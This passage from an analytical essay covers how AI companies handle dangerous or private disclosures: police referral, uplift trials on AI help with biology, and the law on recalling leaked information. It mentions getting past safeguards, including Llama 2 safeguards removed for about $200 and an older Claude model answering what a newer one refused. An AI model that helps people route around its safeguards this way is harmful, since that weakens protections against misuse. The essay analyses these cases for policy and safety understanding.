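Most people who ask about poisons do not want to hurt anyone. They may be writing a novel, studying for an exam or worrying about what a child has swallowed. O'Leary describes referral as a difficult decision for this reason and because OpenAI has to protect the privacy of hundreds of millions of users.

Even very accurate monitoring of a widely used chatbot would produce many mistakes. Suppose 500 million people use it and the company wrongly flags one in 100,000 of them. If the company referred everyone it flagged to the police, they would receive the names of 5,000 innocent people. They might overlook the few dangerous users and would have little time to investigate anyone properly.

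A mistaken referral is itself a disclosure that nobody can fully recall, because the police may keep a record of the private conversation after clearing the person. People who know this may stop asking about their health, their fears or a violent partner, and may switch to models that run on their own computers. *Anthropic's new privacy policy* (2026), an essay on the discussion site LessWrong, objects that the company's good faith has replaced a warrant, and points out that a company can never disclose a conversation it did not receive. A company also cannot notice a dangerous answer in a conversation it did not receive, so wide referral could leave companies with less to monitor.

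Companies do report some kinds of content in large numbers. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 reports to the US clearing house for child exploitation in the first half of 2026. But sexual material involving children is illegal in itself, while a question about a toxin is usually legal and innocent. To assess such a question, reviewers have to infer the user's intentions, and may have only a few sentences to judge from.

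This is a strong argument against automatic referral, but a weaker one against referring the worst conversations in the *Journal*'s report. A user who mentions harming a relative while asking for a poison gives a reviewer much more evidence than the topic alone would. OpenAI may have had good reasons to treat that remark as a joke or a test, but it has not made any public.

One can also object to companies making such judgments at all. ABC7 Los Angeles' *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* (2026) quotes John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, who told the Associated Press that AI companies are making "value judgments at societal scale without any kind of democratic or deliberative oversight". An independent review body would partly address this objection, but its members would also have to read private conversations.

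### Older models that stay available

Companies often strengthen the safeguards on a new model while still offering older models. After Esvelt raised the danger that a microbe posed to agriculture, Anthropic changed Claude's filters so that Claude would refuse to discuss it. When *Times* reporters asked about the microbe, Claude refused but suggested continuing with an earlier version, which gave a detailed answer.

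Alexandra Sanderford, a safety leader at Anthropic, said this was intentional, because older models are less likely to provide harmful information. Anthropic's later report gives this reasoning some support. The bird flu researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude Sonnet 4 and, after Anthropic retired it, with Claude Haiku 4.5. The company estimates that these models gave only limited help, much less than its stronger ones could have. That estimate is plausible, but Anthropic was assessing its own product. The older version that answered the *Times* also described in detail the conditions in which the microbe could ruin thousands of acres of an important crop.

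The reasoning for leaving older models with weaker safeguards also gets weaker over time. Anthropic says that its 2025 models were well below being able to meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous biological research, and that it can no longer say the same of its current models. Once these are the older ones, a company that leaves them with weaker safeguards will be offering much more capable help. It can avoid this by applying each repair to every model it still hosts, or by withdrawing the models it doesn't repair.

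## How much an AI's answer adds to what was already public

AI companies often defend a worrying answer by saying that the user could have found the same information elsewhere. OpenAI said this about the doctor in Gujarat whom police accused of preparing a toxin, and Anthropic said something similar about the software flaws that Fable 5 identified. If a search engine would have given the user the same facts as easily, the AI's answer added very little. But an AI may add a great deal when it explains a difficult method, corrects the user's mistakes or connects facts from many pages.

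The marginal risk argument, as policy researchers call it, counts only the difference between what happens with the AI and what would have happened without it. This is a reasonable way to judge a disclosure, but it requires measuring that difference. Researchers have been trying to do so for dangerous biology since 2023.

### How researchers measure uplift

To measure uplift, the improvement an AI makes over other sources, researchers need a comparison group without the AI. Anthropic argues that this group should use the most easily accessible alternative, the internet.

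Let p₁ be the chance that someone succeeds with the AI and the internet, and p₀ the chance with the internet alone. Researchers can report uplift as a difference, p₁ − p₀, or as a ratio, p₁/p₀. The ratio alone can mislead, because an AI that raises the chance of success from one in a million to four in a million has the same ratio as one that raises it from 10% to 40%.

Neither figure includes the number of people who try, which also affects how many succeed. Suppose 100 people a year attempt a harmful project using the internet, and 1% of them, or one person, succeeds. If AI doubles the success rate to 2% and also makes the project look manageable enough that 300 people try, six succeed. A trial that assigns the task to volunteers can measure the doubled success rate, but not the 200 extra attempts.

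### Two early exercises

*Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access* (Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues, 2023) describes a hackathon at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which seventeen people pretended to be terrorists trying to obtain the virus behind the 1918 influenza pandemic. The organisers chose this virus partly because most people today have some immunity to it. The participants asked openly malicious questions of two versions of Llama 2, a Meta model with published weights. One version still had Meta's safeguards and usually refused. Developers had removed the safeguards from the other for about $200, and it nearly always tried to help. Nobody obtained everything they needed in the one to three hours available, though one person came close.

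The hackathon couldn't measure how much the model added to what people could find online, because no group worked with the internet alone. Gopal and colleagues acknowledged that a skilled enough person could already work out several routes from websites and scientific papers. The model also invented references, which wasted a lot of the participants' time.

In an exercise that Mouton, Lucas and Guest of the research institute RAND published in 2024, thirty-six people worked in small teams to plan a biological attack, some with only the internet and others with one of two chatbots as well. Expert judges scored how workable the plans were, and the differences were not statistically significant. Teams with one chatbot scored slightly worse than the internet-only teams, and teams with the other scored slightly better. The chatbots still had their safeguards and sometimes refused to help, so the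 result partly reflects those refusals.

Both exercises are now mostly of historical interest. The models were much weaker than today's, and nobody tried to carry out any of the plans in a laboratory.

### Novices in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial in a physical laboratory of how much LLMs help novices with biology. The few earlier trials were mostly very small or short. From June to August 2025, the research organisation Active Site gave 153 people with little laboratory experience up to 39 four-hour sessions to complete five tasks. The tasks resembled the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence, with a harmless virus as the end product.

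The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use language models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. They told participants what to achieve but not how, and participants had to pick the right materials from a long inventory. The models came from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI and ran without safety classifiers, so those filters could not have hindered any participant.

Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed the three core tasks. The ratio of the AI group's success rate to the internet group's is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with the AI cutting the success rate to about a quarter or multiplying it by about 2.6. Hong and colleagues calculate that, with so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds of success.

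Other results tended to be better for the AI group. In the task of keeping cells alive and growing, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. The AI group also had a higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. When the researchers later combined all five tasks in a statistical model, they estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They conclude that the average benefit was probably modest and unlikely to have exceeded a factor of about 2.6.

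The result surprised most of those who had made predictions. Biology experts and superforecasters (people with strong records in forecasting contests) had expected 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group to complete the core tasks.

### Novices at a computer

Trials in which people only answer questions or write plans have found much larger effects. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices biology problems from eight sets, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten participants without a scientific background alternated between working with and without AI. The other 47, who had technical backgrounds and could program, each worked under one condition, usually on a single task. The novices were 4.16 times as accurate with AI as with the internet alone (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87).

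Novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four problem sets for which the researchers had expert scores, though the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question and could not use AI. The models often did better alone than with a novice using them, so the participants were not getting the models' best work. Despite the models' safeguards, nearly 90% of participants reported little difficulty in getting information that could also serve a harmful purpose.

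The UK government's AI Security Institute tested whether non-experts could write instructions for recreating a virus in the laboratory. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that the odds of writing feasible instructions were 4.7 times as high with AI as with the internet alone (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* describes this as making success almost five times more likely, but the probability of success rises by a smaller factor than the odds. If, hypothetically, 20% of the internet group had succeeded, their odds would be 1 to 4. Multiplying those odds by 4.7 gives a success rate of 54%, which is 2.7 times as high.

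Anthropic has run smaller planning trials. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) describes one in which groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only the internet, and another also had Claude with its safeguards removed. Zhang and colleagues report that the trials found notable uplift, which contributed to Anthropic's decision to apply stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4. The institute listed no such trial by any of the six other companies it assessed.

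| Trial | Participants | Task | Result with AI, compared with the internet alone | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues, planned analysis | 153 novices | Three core laboratory tasks | 0.79 times the success rate | 0.24 to 2.62 |
| Hong and colleagues, later combined analysis | The same 153 | A typical laboratory task | 1.42 times the success rate | 0.74 to 2.62 |
| UK AISI | Non-experts | Writing laboratory instructions | 4.7 times the odds of a feasible set | 2.8 to 7.9 |
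| Zhang and colleagues | 57 novices | Biology problems on a computer | 4.16 times the accuracy | 2.63 to 6.87 |

### Why the results differ

The most obvious explanation is that the trials measured different things. In a computer-based trial, a participant succeeds by correctly answering a question about cells, but in a laboratory the participant also has to keep the cells alive for weeks.

One hard step can also hide a real benefit of AI in a trial's results. Suppose, with invented figures, that a project has five steps. With the internet alone, a novice has a 60% chance of completing each of the first four and a 10% chance of completing the last. If AI raises the first four to 80% but doesn't help with the last, the chance of finishing the whole project roughly triples, from 1.3% to 4.1%. With 77 people in each group, about one would succeed without AI and about three with it, a difference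 too small to distinguish reliably from chance.

The models also gave bad advice. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) describes how researchers from RAND and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio reviewed the conversations and notebooks from the Active Site trial. One task began with a choice that participants could make entirely on a computer. According to the original analysis, 56 people in the AI group chose correctly but only 12 completed the task, so hands-on skill looked like the main obstacle. The researchers found from the notebooks that only 29 had used both the right materials and the right method in their last attempt. The success rate was 41% among those 29, compared with 21% among the original 56.

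This weakens the argument that the trial failed to find uplift because AI cannot teach people to work with their hands. It does not prove that the other participants would have succeeded with better advice, since they might have made another mistake later.

For one set of virology problems in the computer-based trial, the researchers gave every novice the key published paper. Scale AI, which ran the trial with SecureBio, thinks this probably reduced the benefit of AI on those problems. If so, part of what AI normally contributes is finding the right public document. That supports the companies' claim that the information was already available, but it also shows that availability is a poor test of how much AI adds, because the paper would have been just as public if the novices had needed to find it themselves.

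### Whether hands-on skill is the real barrier

Sceptics say the evidence that AI helps people cause biological harm is weak, because it comes mostly from quizzes and written plans. They also say that carrying out even a perfect plan requires tacit knowledge, the unwritten skill of working at a laboratory bench. The Active Site trial gives this second point some support, because both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model. People seem to learn some techniques better by watching than by reading.

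The trial also made the work easier than it would be in reality by providing a fully equipped laboratory and the necessary materials, which an attacker would have to obtain without attracting attention. Hong and colleagues warn against concluding from the trial that a novice could set up a laboratory or complete such a project independently.

Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, reply that “tacit knowledge” covers skills that vary widely in difficulty. They estimate that a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it. Learning to follow a whole procedure and recognise common failures takes weeks to months by their estimate, and learning to diagnose a failure that nobody has documented takes years. They accept that this expert judgment is a real barrier, but argue that the simplest forms of misuse do not require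 it. They work for SecureBio, whose purpose is to prevent such misuse, though they draw on about 60 years of combined laboratory experience.

The trial partly supports them. Experts had expected novices to struggle to grow cells because the work depends so much on touch and judgment, yet more than half of the internet group succeeded. If people can learn the skill from free videos, it is a weaker barrier than sceptics believe, but people also need AI less to overcome it.

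Models can now help with some of the harder skills too. A user can describe a failed experiment, or upload a photograph of it, and ask what went wrong. UK AISI found that models were up to 90% better than human experts at giving this kind of advice. Transformer also quotes the institute's finding, from internal studies, that novices with access to AI can succeed at hard laboratory tasks. The institute has published few details of those studies, and success with AI shows uplift only if similar people fail without it.

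Nobody has publicly shown an AI helping a novice to make a dangerous pathogen. Such an experiment would be dangerous, so researchers have to use harmless substitutes and infer from the results whether an AI could help.

Novices may also be the wrong people to study, because the users in Anthropic's report on possible weapons research were working scientists, who already have the practical skills and are better at noticing when a model is wrong. METR (2026), which evaluates AI models and whose staff helped with the Active Site trial, points out that testing how AI helps teams of experts will be much harder, because experts are difficult to recruit and the work is riskier.

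### How quickly a trial goes out of date

According to METR, the Active Site trial required four people's full attention for more than a year and cost $1.9 million. AI companies launched four frontier models while it was running. When Hong and colleagues published the results in February 2026, the models most participants had used were at least eight months old.

Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the important mistakes the researchers saw in the transcripts, and cope better with badly worded questions. They expect a new trial to find more uplift. Planning tasks already provide some evidence for this. *Section 2*, an outside summary of Anthropic's safety report on Claude Mythos Preview, reports a trial in which people wrote virology procedures. Those using Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical errors, compared with 6.6 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 5.6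 for the older Opus 4.5, so a newer model is not always more helpful. Nobody in the trial produced a complete procedure.

Queen and Zou (2026), in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, tested 50 widely cited claims about language models on 20 newer models. They found that 44% of the effects had largely disappeared and another 34% had weakened, mostly within 15 months of publication. Most of the claims that expired were about things models could not do, so evidence that a model fails to help should go out of date faster than evidence that it helps.

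Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* that many of the biology questions used to test models are no longer informative. Models have recently improved mostly on the difficult tasks that researchers consider most relevant to real dangers.

METR proposes running laboratory trials about twice a year. If a trial reveals a problem, the company can tighten the safeguards on a model it hosts, and a few months of higher risk may be tolerable if misuse is unlikely. METR limits the proposal to releases a company can reverse, which excludes models with published weights.

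The Active Site trial is old, but it is still useful for judging the dangerous ChatGPT answers reported by the *Wall Street Journal*, because both date from the summer of 2025. The trial suggests that users who received advice on complicated laboratory work probably got only modest help. It is much less reassuring about poisons, the subject of most of the questions, because some poisons take far less skill to make than a virus.

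A flawed answer that a user has saved can also be improved later. A user who received flawed instructions in 2025 could show them to a more capable model in 2026 and ask for corrections. If that model's safeguards fail, the user ends up with better instructions than the ones disclosed in 2025.

### How much this changes the risk

Danger can increase by less than the uplift measured in a trial. The forecasters who predicted the trial's results also considered a future trial in which AI made novices five times as successful. Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that they associated that result with a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. The gap makes sense because an attacker also needs a motive, money and materials, which AI affects much less than knowledge.

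Doubling a small risk can still be very serious if an outbreak could kill millions of people. But an uplift figure of 4 or 5 from a computer-based trial does not measure how much more dangerous the world has become.

### Facts that are public but hard to find

The same question applies to personal information. Most adults have left details about themselves in court files, local newspapers, old forum posts and official registers. Anyone may look at these, but hardly anyone does, because finding them and connecting them to the right person takes effort. That effort gives people some protection, which lawyers call practical obscurity.

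The term comes from a 1989 US Supreme Court decision, *Department of Justice v. Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press*. Journalists had used the Freedom of Information Act to request the FBI's summary of a businessman's arrests and convictions. They argued that these events were already matters of public record. The Court ruled that the FBI could withhold the summary, citing "a vast difference" between records that someone might find by searching courthouses and police stations across the country and a computerised summary held in one place. In the Court's view, compiling the facts created a privacy interest that might not have existed for each fact alone.

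The decision concerned what a government agency must release, so it doesn't directly restrict an AI company. But its reasoning applies rather well to chatbots, which can do much of the searching and compiling that used to deter people.

Woodrow Hartzog and Frederic Stutzman extended the idea to the internet in *The Case for Online Obscurity* (2013). They argue that information online is obscure if it lacks at least one of four things that people need to find or understand it. AI affects each to a different extent.

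| What makes information easy to find or understand | How an AI system can change it |
|---|---|
| Search visibility: a search engine lists the page | The system can run dozens of searches and read pages that few people would reach |
| Open access: no password or privacy setting blocks the page | Little change, unless the system is working through an account that already has access |
| Identification: the page shows whom it is about | The system can link a username on one site to a real name on another |
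| Clarity: an outsider can understand what the page means | The system can translate the text, explain jargon or supply missing context |

Hartzog and Stutzman treat obscurity as a matter of degree. Someone who mentions an illness under a nickname on a small forum has disclosed it, but not to their employer. ChatGPT's research tool removed this kind of obscurity without breaking into anything when it found the name of someone's cat in the code of a web page.

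### Five public facts about one person

Suppose that the clinic's chatbot had never leaked the patient's diagnosis. A curious colleague might still learn it from five public pages, all invented here:

1. On a craft forum, someone with an unusual username writes about making quilts in a small town.
2. On a health forum two years earlier, someone with the same username asks about the side effects of a medicine that doctors prescribe mainly for one illness.
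3. The programme of a craft fair lists that username beside the patient's full name.
4. Her employer's newsletter welcomes her back after three months' leave.
5. A charity's website thanks her for raising money for research into the same illness.

No page gives her diagnosis, but the craft fair programme connects her name to the username, the health forum suggests the illness, and the newsletter and the charity make it seem more likely. If her colleague asks a chatbot with web search what it can find out about her, one answer might combine her name, town, employer, probable illness and the approximate date of her treatment into a profile that did not exist anywhere before.

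The formula n × p from the uplift trials also works here. Suppose 200 people are mildly curious about her over several years. Without AI, only two would spend an afternoon searching. If each has a 50% chance of finding and correctly connecting each page, the chance of getting all five is 0.5⁵, or about 3%, and the expected number of people who assemble the profile is 0.06. With AI, all 200 might type a question. If the chatbot finds and correctly connects each page 95% of the time, it gets all five 77% of the time, and about 155 people receive the profile.

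In this example, AI makes each search about 25 times as likely to succeed. It increases the number of people searching even more, by a factor of 100, because people will search out of casual curiosity when an answer takes only a few seconds.

The profile may also be wrong. If the patient asked about the medicine for her mother, the chatbot has given her colleagues a false diagnosis. The chatbot may confuse two people with the same name, as ChatGPT did when it gave the journalist Matt Novak another Matt Novak's phone number.

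A patch can still reduce the harm even though the information was already public. If the company trains its chatbot to refuse 90% of such requests about private individuals, the number of people who receive the profile falls from about 155 to about 15. The patient can also ask the fair to take down the programme that links her name to her username.

The marginal risk argument has some force here too. Websites in the United States already sell reports on private individuals for a few dollars, and wealthier people can hire an investigator. An AI that gives out only what such a report contains adds fairly little. People also have good reasons to look someone up, such as before meeting a stranger from a dating site or hiring a childminder. But an inference about someone's health is very different from the dated list of addresses in such a report.

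### What "already public" excuses

The defence that information was already public is strongest when the user could have found it just as quickly and in much the same form. A chatbot discloses nothing that matters when it gives a pharmacy's phone number or repeats the warning printed on a bottle of bleach. Blocking such answers would inconvenience many people for almost no gain in safety or privacy.

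The defence that information was already public is much weaker when the user receives an assembled profile, a corrected procedure or an explanation suited to a beginner. The facts in the answer may all be public, but the work of selecting and connecting them is new. A company that relies on this defence could test it by giving ordinary people the same question, a search engine and an hour. If they usually produced an equally useful answer, the company would have a good case.

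The comparison also has to exclude other chatbots, or at least count them separately. After the Fable 5 withdrawal, Anthropic showed that eight other models could write the same demonstration code, which is relevant to whether withdrawing one model helps. But if ten companies all offer the same dangerous answer, each can truthfully say its own model adds nothing, even though together they add a great deal.

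Some information is public only because of an earlier leak. The shared ChatGPT conversations were on the open web for months, and many working access keys still are. An AI that repeats them may expose them to people who would never have looked in an archive, so the earlier leak does little to justify repeating them.

Finally, the defence covers only the answer, and does not excuse a company that ignores a user's stated wish to hurt someone.

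## What courts and data protection law can call back

A court can order a person to give information back, destroy it or keep quiet about it, and can fine or jail them for refusing. An AI company has no such power over the people who receive a disclosure. If the man at the clinic started telling people about the stranger's diagnosis, she could ask a judge to stop him. The order's effect would depend on who already had the information and whether the law still protects a fact that other people know.

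### When courts treat a secret as lost

American judges have recognized that disclosing a secret cannot be undone. In *In re Copley Press* (2008), the Ninth Circuit, a US federal appeals court, considered whether someone could appeal immediately against an order to unseal court papers. Usually a party has to wait until the whole case is over. The court allowed the appeal because "secrecy is a one-way street", and winning later would be pointless once the public had read the papers.

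Publication can also end a secret's legal protection. The D.C. Circuit (2007), another federal appeals court, repeated that grand jury material may lose its protected status when it becomes "sufficiently widely known". But the court refused to unseal everything the publisher Dow Jones had requested, so the disclosure of some facts did not lead it to release all the rest.

In the *Spycatcher* litigation, the British government obtained temporary injunctions in 1986 that stopped two newspapers from reporting the allegations of Peter Wright, a retired intelligence officer. Wright's book went on sale in the United States in July 1987. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, at first kept the injunctions in place, but in October 1988 it refused to make them permanent because publication abroad had already destroyed the secrecy they were meant to protect. The *Sunday Times* still had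 to hand over its profits from an extract it had printed just before the American release. In 1991 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Britain had violated the newspapers' freedom of expression by keeping the injunctions after the book came out in America.

If a chatbot disclosed a company's confidential plans and they spread widely, the company might win damages from whoever was at fault, but a court would be unlikely to forbid everyone else from discussing the plans.

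### When the facts are private and already online

Privacy can survive publication better than confidentiality does. According to UKSC Blog's *Case Comment*, a British tabloid told a celebrity, known in court as PJS, in January 2016 that it planned to publish a story about his sex life. A judge refused an injunction, but the Court of Appeal granted one a week later. In early April an American magazine named the people involved, and articles followed in Canada and Scotland and on many websites. The tabloid's publisher then asked the Court of Appeal to lift the injunction.

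In *PJS v News Group Newspapers Ltd* (2016), the UK Supreme Court voted four to one to keep an injunction against a newspaper story about a celebrity in place until trial. The Court of Appeal had agreed to lift it, and anyone in England could have found the names with a short search. HSF Kramer's *Supreme Court upholds celebrity injunction* (2016) explains that the outcome of a confidentiality case depends on how much of the material is already public. Privacy law also protects people from intrusion, as the Human Rights Law Centre's *The right to privacy in the internet age* points out, and a newspaper story would have intruded on PJS and his family again. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, the lead judge, Lord Mance, expected a "media storm" if the injunction ended. The court also recognised that damages paid afterwards are not always an effective remedy.

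The injunction stopped one more large disclosure, which the court thought worth doing although thousands of people already knew. It did not recall the information from any of them. People who favour fast repair reason similarly, and this reasoning suits the case of the clinic's patient well. Even if the man had told three colleagues, an English judge could reasonably order him not to tell a fourth.

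This protection has a limit. In 2008 Max Mosley, the head of motor racing's governing body, asked an English court for an injunction against a video that people had already viewed more than a million times online. The judge refused because he thought an order would no longer make any practical difference. Mosley later won damages.

American law offers less protection. In *Florida Star v. B.J.F.* (1989), a sheriff's department accidentally left a rape victim's full name in a report it made available to journalists, and a newspaper printed the name. The US Supreme Court overturned the damages she had won because the newspaper had lawfully obtained a true fact about a matter of public significance. Publishing a diagnosis is harder to justify than publishing a crime report. But an American claim for disclosing private facts usually requires wide publicity, so a man who told only the patient's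 employer might not be liable to her.

### Documents sent to the wrong side

Lawyers have a procedure for taking information back, and they use it often. In a large American lawsuit, each side may have to give the other many thousands of documents. Some turn out to be privileged, meaning that they contain confidential legal advice that the other side has no right to see. Under Federal Rule of Evidence 502, the sender keeps the privilege if three things are true:

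1. The disclosure was a mistake.
2. The sender had taken reasonable steps to prevent it.
3. The sender promptly took reasonable steps to correct it.

Under a related rule of civil procedure, once the sender gives notice, the recipient must promptly return, set aside or destroy the copies, must not use or disclose their contents until the judge has settled any dispute, and must try to retrieve any copies passed on to others.

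The opposing lawyer may remember what the document said, and that may influence how the lawyer prepares for trial. But the rule recalls the document itself, and the judge will refuse to admit it, so the information is largely useless as evidence. A sender who was careless beforehand or slow to respond afterwards may lose this protection, which encourages senders to prevent disclosures and to act quickly when they happen.

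The procedure works because the sender knows who has the document and the court already has authority over that person. It can occasionally reach people outside the lawsuit. After lawyers' documents in a lawsuit went to *The Oregonian* by mistake, an appeals court held that a judge could order the newspaper to return or destroy them. The newspaper had put itself under the court's authority by asking for access to documents in the case, according to Stracher Law, a media law firm. The firm also describes a client who published sealed material. The court admitted that it could not stop the publication but punished the client by revoking a press pass.

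The same procedure would be much less effective for most disclosures by an AI.

| Recipient | Does anyone know who it is? | Can a court give it orders? | Can anyone check the deletion? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opposing lawyer | Yes | Yes | Partly; a false statement could end the lawyer's career |
| Chatbot user | The AI company may have a name or payment details | Usually, if the user lives in the same country | Only for copies on the company's systems |
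| Public archive | Yes | Yes, in the country where it operates | Yes for the public page, but not for copies that others downloaded |
| Anonymous forum | Perhaps the operator, but seldom the readers | Often not | No |

In a 2009 case, the recipient of a misdirected email was in a similar position to a chatbot's user. An employee of Rocky Mountain Bank in Wyoming had emailed the details of 1,325 customers to the wrong Gmail address. The recipient did not answer the bank's request to delete the message, and Google would not identify the account's owner without a court order. A judge ordered Google to deactivate the account and to say whether anyone was using it. Nobody had opened the message, and Google deleted it. The recall succeeded because the message was still unread on Google's servers, but a chatbot's user normally reads the answer as it appears.

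A public archive may not need a court order to withhold material, since the Internet Archive was probably willing to exclude the shared ChatGPT conversations on request. An order would not bind people who had already downloaded the conversations unless someone sued each of them separately.

Getting information removed from a forum is harder still, because the person who posted it may have used a false name, and the operator may be abroad or protected by law. In *Hassell v. Bird* (2018), the victim had won a defamation case against a reviewer in a lower court, but the California Supreme Court ruled that the review site Yelp did not have to remove the reviews, because a federal statute protects websites that host what their users write.

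### The European right to erasure

Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, people can ask an organisation to erase their personal data without going to court first. Article 17 requires the organisation to erase the data without undue delay in certain cases, such as when it has used the data unlawfully or no longer needs it. The exceptions include those for freedom of expression, archiving in the public interest and legal claims.

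Two further duties concern copies held elsewhere. An organisation that made the data public must take reasonable steps to tell others who are using it that the person wants links and copies erased. Under Article 19, it must also tell each recipient to whom it disclosed the data, unless that is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. It must name the recipients if the person asks. These duties partly meet the first two conditions for recall, knowing who the holders are and reaching them. But notifying a recipient does not delete its copy, and the exception for impossible or disproportionate effort covers many of the recipients who matter most.

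The GDPR also does not apply to what people do for purely personal purposes. If the man at the clinic keeps a screenshot on his phone and shows nobody, the patient probably can't use Article 17 against him. She can ask the clinic to correct its systems and tell her what happened, but the screenshot is the most important copy, and for that she would have to rely on ordinary privacy law. If he posts it on a public website, he loses the exemption.

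The law can also prevent deletion. In May 2025, a US judge ordered OpenAI to preserve chat logs that it would otherwise have deleted, including conversations that users had deleted, because *The New York Times* and other publishers wanted evidence for their copyright case. OpenAI's obligation to preserve new chats ended that September.

People can sometimes get compensation when erasure fails, but not for every mistake. In a German case that reached the EU's Court of Justice in 2024, staff at an electronics shop gave one customer's paperwork, including his address, income and bank details, to another customer. The staff got it back within about half an hour. The court held that the first customer could not claim damages merely because he feared that the other might have copied it, if the other had evidently never read it. This paperwork and the bank's email could both be recalled because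 nobody had read them. The clinic's patient would have a much stronger claim.

The same court moved closer to requiring prevention in *Russmedia* (December 2025). On a Romanian website, someone had posted a false advertisement that presented a woman as offering sexual services and included her photographs and phone number. The operator removed it less than an hour after she complained, but other websites had already copied it. The court ruled that such an operator must identify advertisements containing sensitive personal data before publishing them, check that the advertiser is the person concerned or has that person's consent, and take security measures to limit copying. The ruling concerns online marketplaces, and AI companies do not necessarily have identical duties. But it makes it harder for a company to argue in Europe that removing sensitive material within an hour is enough.

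### Removing a page from search results

Courts can sometimes make information hard to find when they cannot remove it. In 1998 the Spanish newspaper *La Vanguardia* printed official notices about the forced sale of Mario Costeja González's property to recover social security debts. More than a decade later, a Google search for his name still returned the notices. Spain's data protection authority rejected his complaint against the newspaper, which had printed them lawfully, but upheld his complaint against Google.

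The EU's Court of Justice agreed with Spain's data protection authority in *Google Spain* (2014). A search engine must remove a page from the results for a person's name if the information is inadequate, irrelevant or excessive, unless the public has a stronger interest in finding it, as it might for a politician. This applies even to lawful pages. The page stays online, and searches without the person's name may still find it. In 2019 the court ruled that EU law does not require Google to delist a page worldwide.

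Delisting restores some of the practical obscurity that a search engine removed, but as with the shared ChatGPT conversations, it mainly protects against people who look no further than a name search. A complaint can also publicize the information, as it did for Costeja González, whose old debts are now far better known than if he had never complained.

A chatbot can get around delisting if it finds the page through a different search and connects it to the person by itself. Blocking the chatbot's answers about that person's debts would be the nearest equivalent to delisting and would have much the same limits.

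### Whether a model itself contains personal data

The right to erasure applies only to personal data, so European regulators have had to decide whether a model's weights can contain any. If they can, a person may be able to demand changes to the model, and a company that only runs another firm's model may have duties too. If they can't, the person can object only to what goes into the system and what comes out.

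In a July 2024 discussion paper, Hamburg's data protection authority concluded that a model's weights record mathematical relationships between tokens, not information about identifiable people, so merely storing a model is not processing personal data. People would still have rights over the model's inputs and outputs. A company that trained a model unlawfully could be penalised for the training, but in the authority's view this would not make it unlawful for someone else to use the model.

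The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national authorities, disagreed that December. Its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) observes that personal data may remain "absorbed" in a model's weights even when nobody designed the model to reveal it. A model is anonymous only if the chance is insignificant both that someone could extract personal data about people in its training data and that ordinary questions would produce it. Authorities have to decide case by case, considering all the means people are reasonably likely to use to obtain the data.

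The EDPB also considered how unlawful training should affect a model's later use. If the model still contains personal data and the same company uses it, the authority must decide how far the original violation affects that use. If another company uses the model, the authority should look at whether that company properly checked how the developer made it. If the developer truly made the model anonymous first, the violation should not affect its later use. CMS's *EDPB Opinion 28/2024* lists the penalties an authority might impose for unlawful training, including fines, deletion of some or all of the dataset, and an order to retrain the model.

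The strongest case for regulating outputs is *LLMs Are Not Databases*, from the International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), a US research organisation. It argues that memorization is rare and that harm occurs only when a model reveals something. Most US privacy statutes already regulate disclosure or misuse by particular organisations. The federal health privacy law, for example, covers hospitals, insurers and firms that handle records for them. It could apply to a clinic whose chatbot revealed a diagnosis, but generally not to a developer that trained a model on public web pages mentioning illnesses. ICLE also argues that treating an invented fact about someone as a leaked record would discourage useful products without protecting anyone's secrets.

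Two of ICLE's points are weaker than they look. It calculates that only about 0.1% of GPT-2's outputs contained memorized text by dividing 604 confirmed cases by more than 600,000 outputs. But Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues checked only 1,800 of those outputs, so the real share could be much higher. ICLE also argues that California's privacy law doesn't cover model weights unless someone can reasonably link them to a person or they produce a disclosure. But under an amendment in force since January 2025, personal information can exist in AI systems "capable of outputting personal information". That wording depends on what a system can produce, so it applies before anyone has received an answer.

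Courts have split on a similar issue in copyright law, which is whether a model contains copies of its training data. In November 2025, a Munich court held that OpenAI's models contained copies of song lyrics they had memorized. In the same month, the High Court in London held that the image generator Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy, because it did not store the pictures used to train it. The two cases involved different models and different laws, and neither involved a privacy claim.

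The evidence on extraction fits the EDPB's position better than Hamburg's. If researchers can recover contact details from a released model, it is hard to maintain that its weights hold no personal data in any form. Regulating outputs may still give a person nearly everything they need when one company hosts the model, because that company can block the answer. It works badly when the weights are published, because users can leave the filters off and the GDPR does not apply to someone who runs a downloaded model for purely personal purposes.

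### What the EU may change

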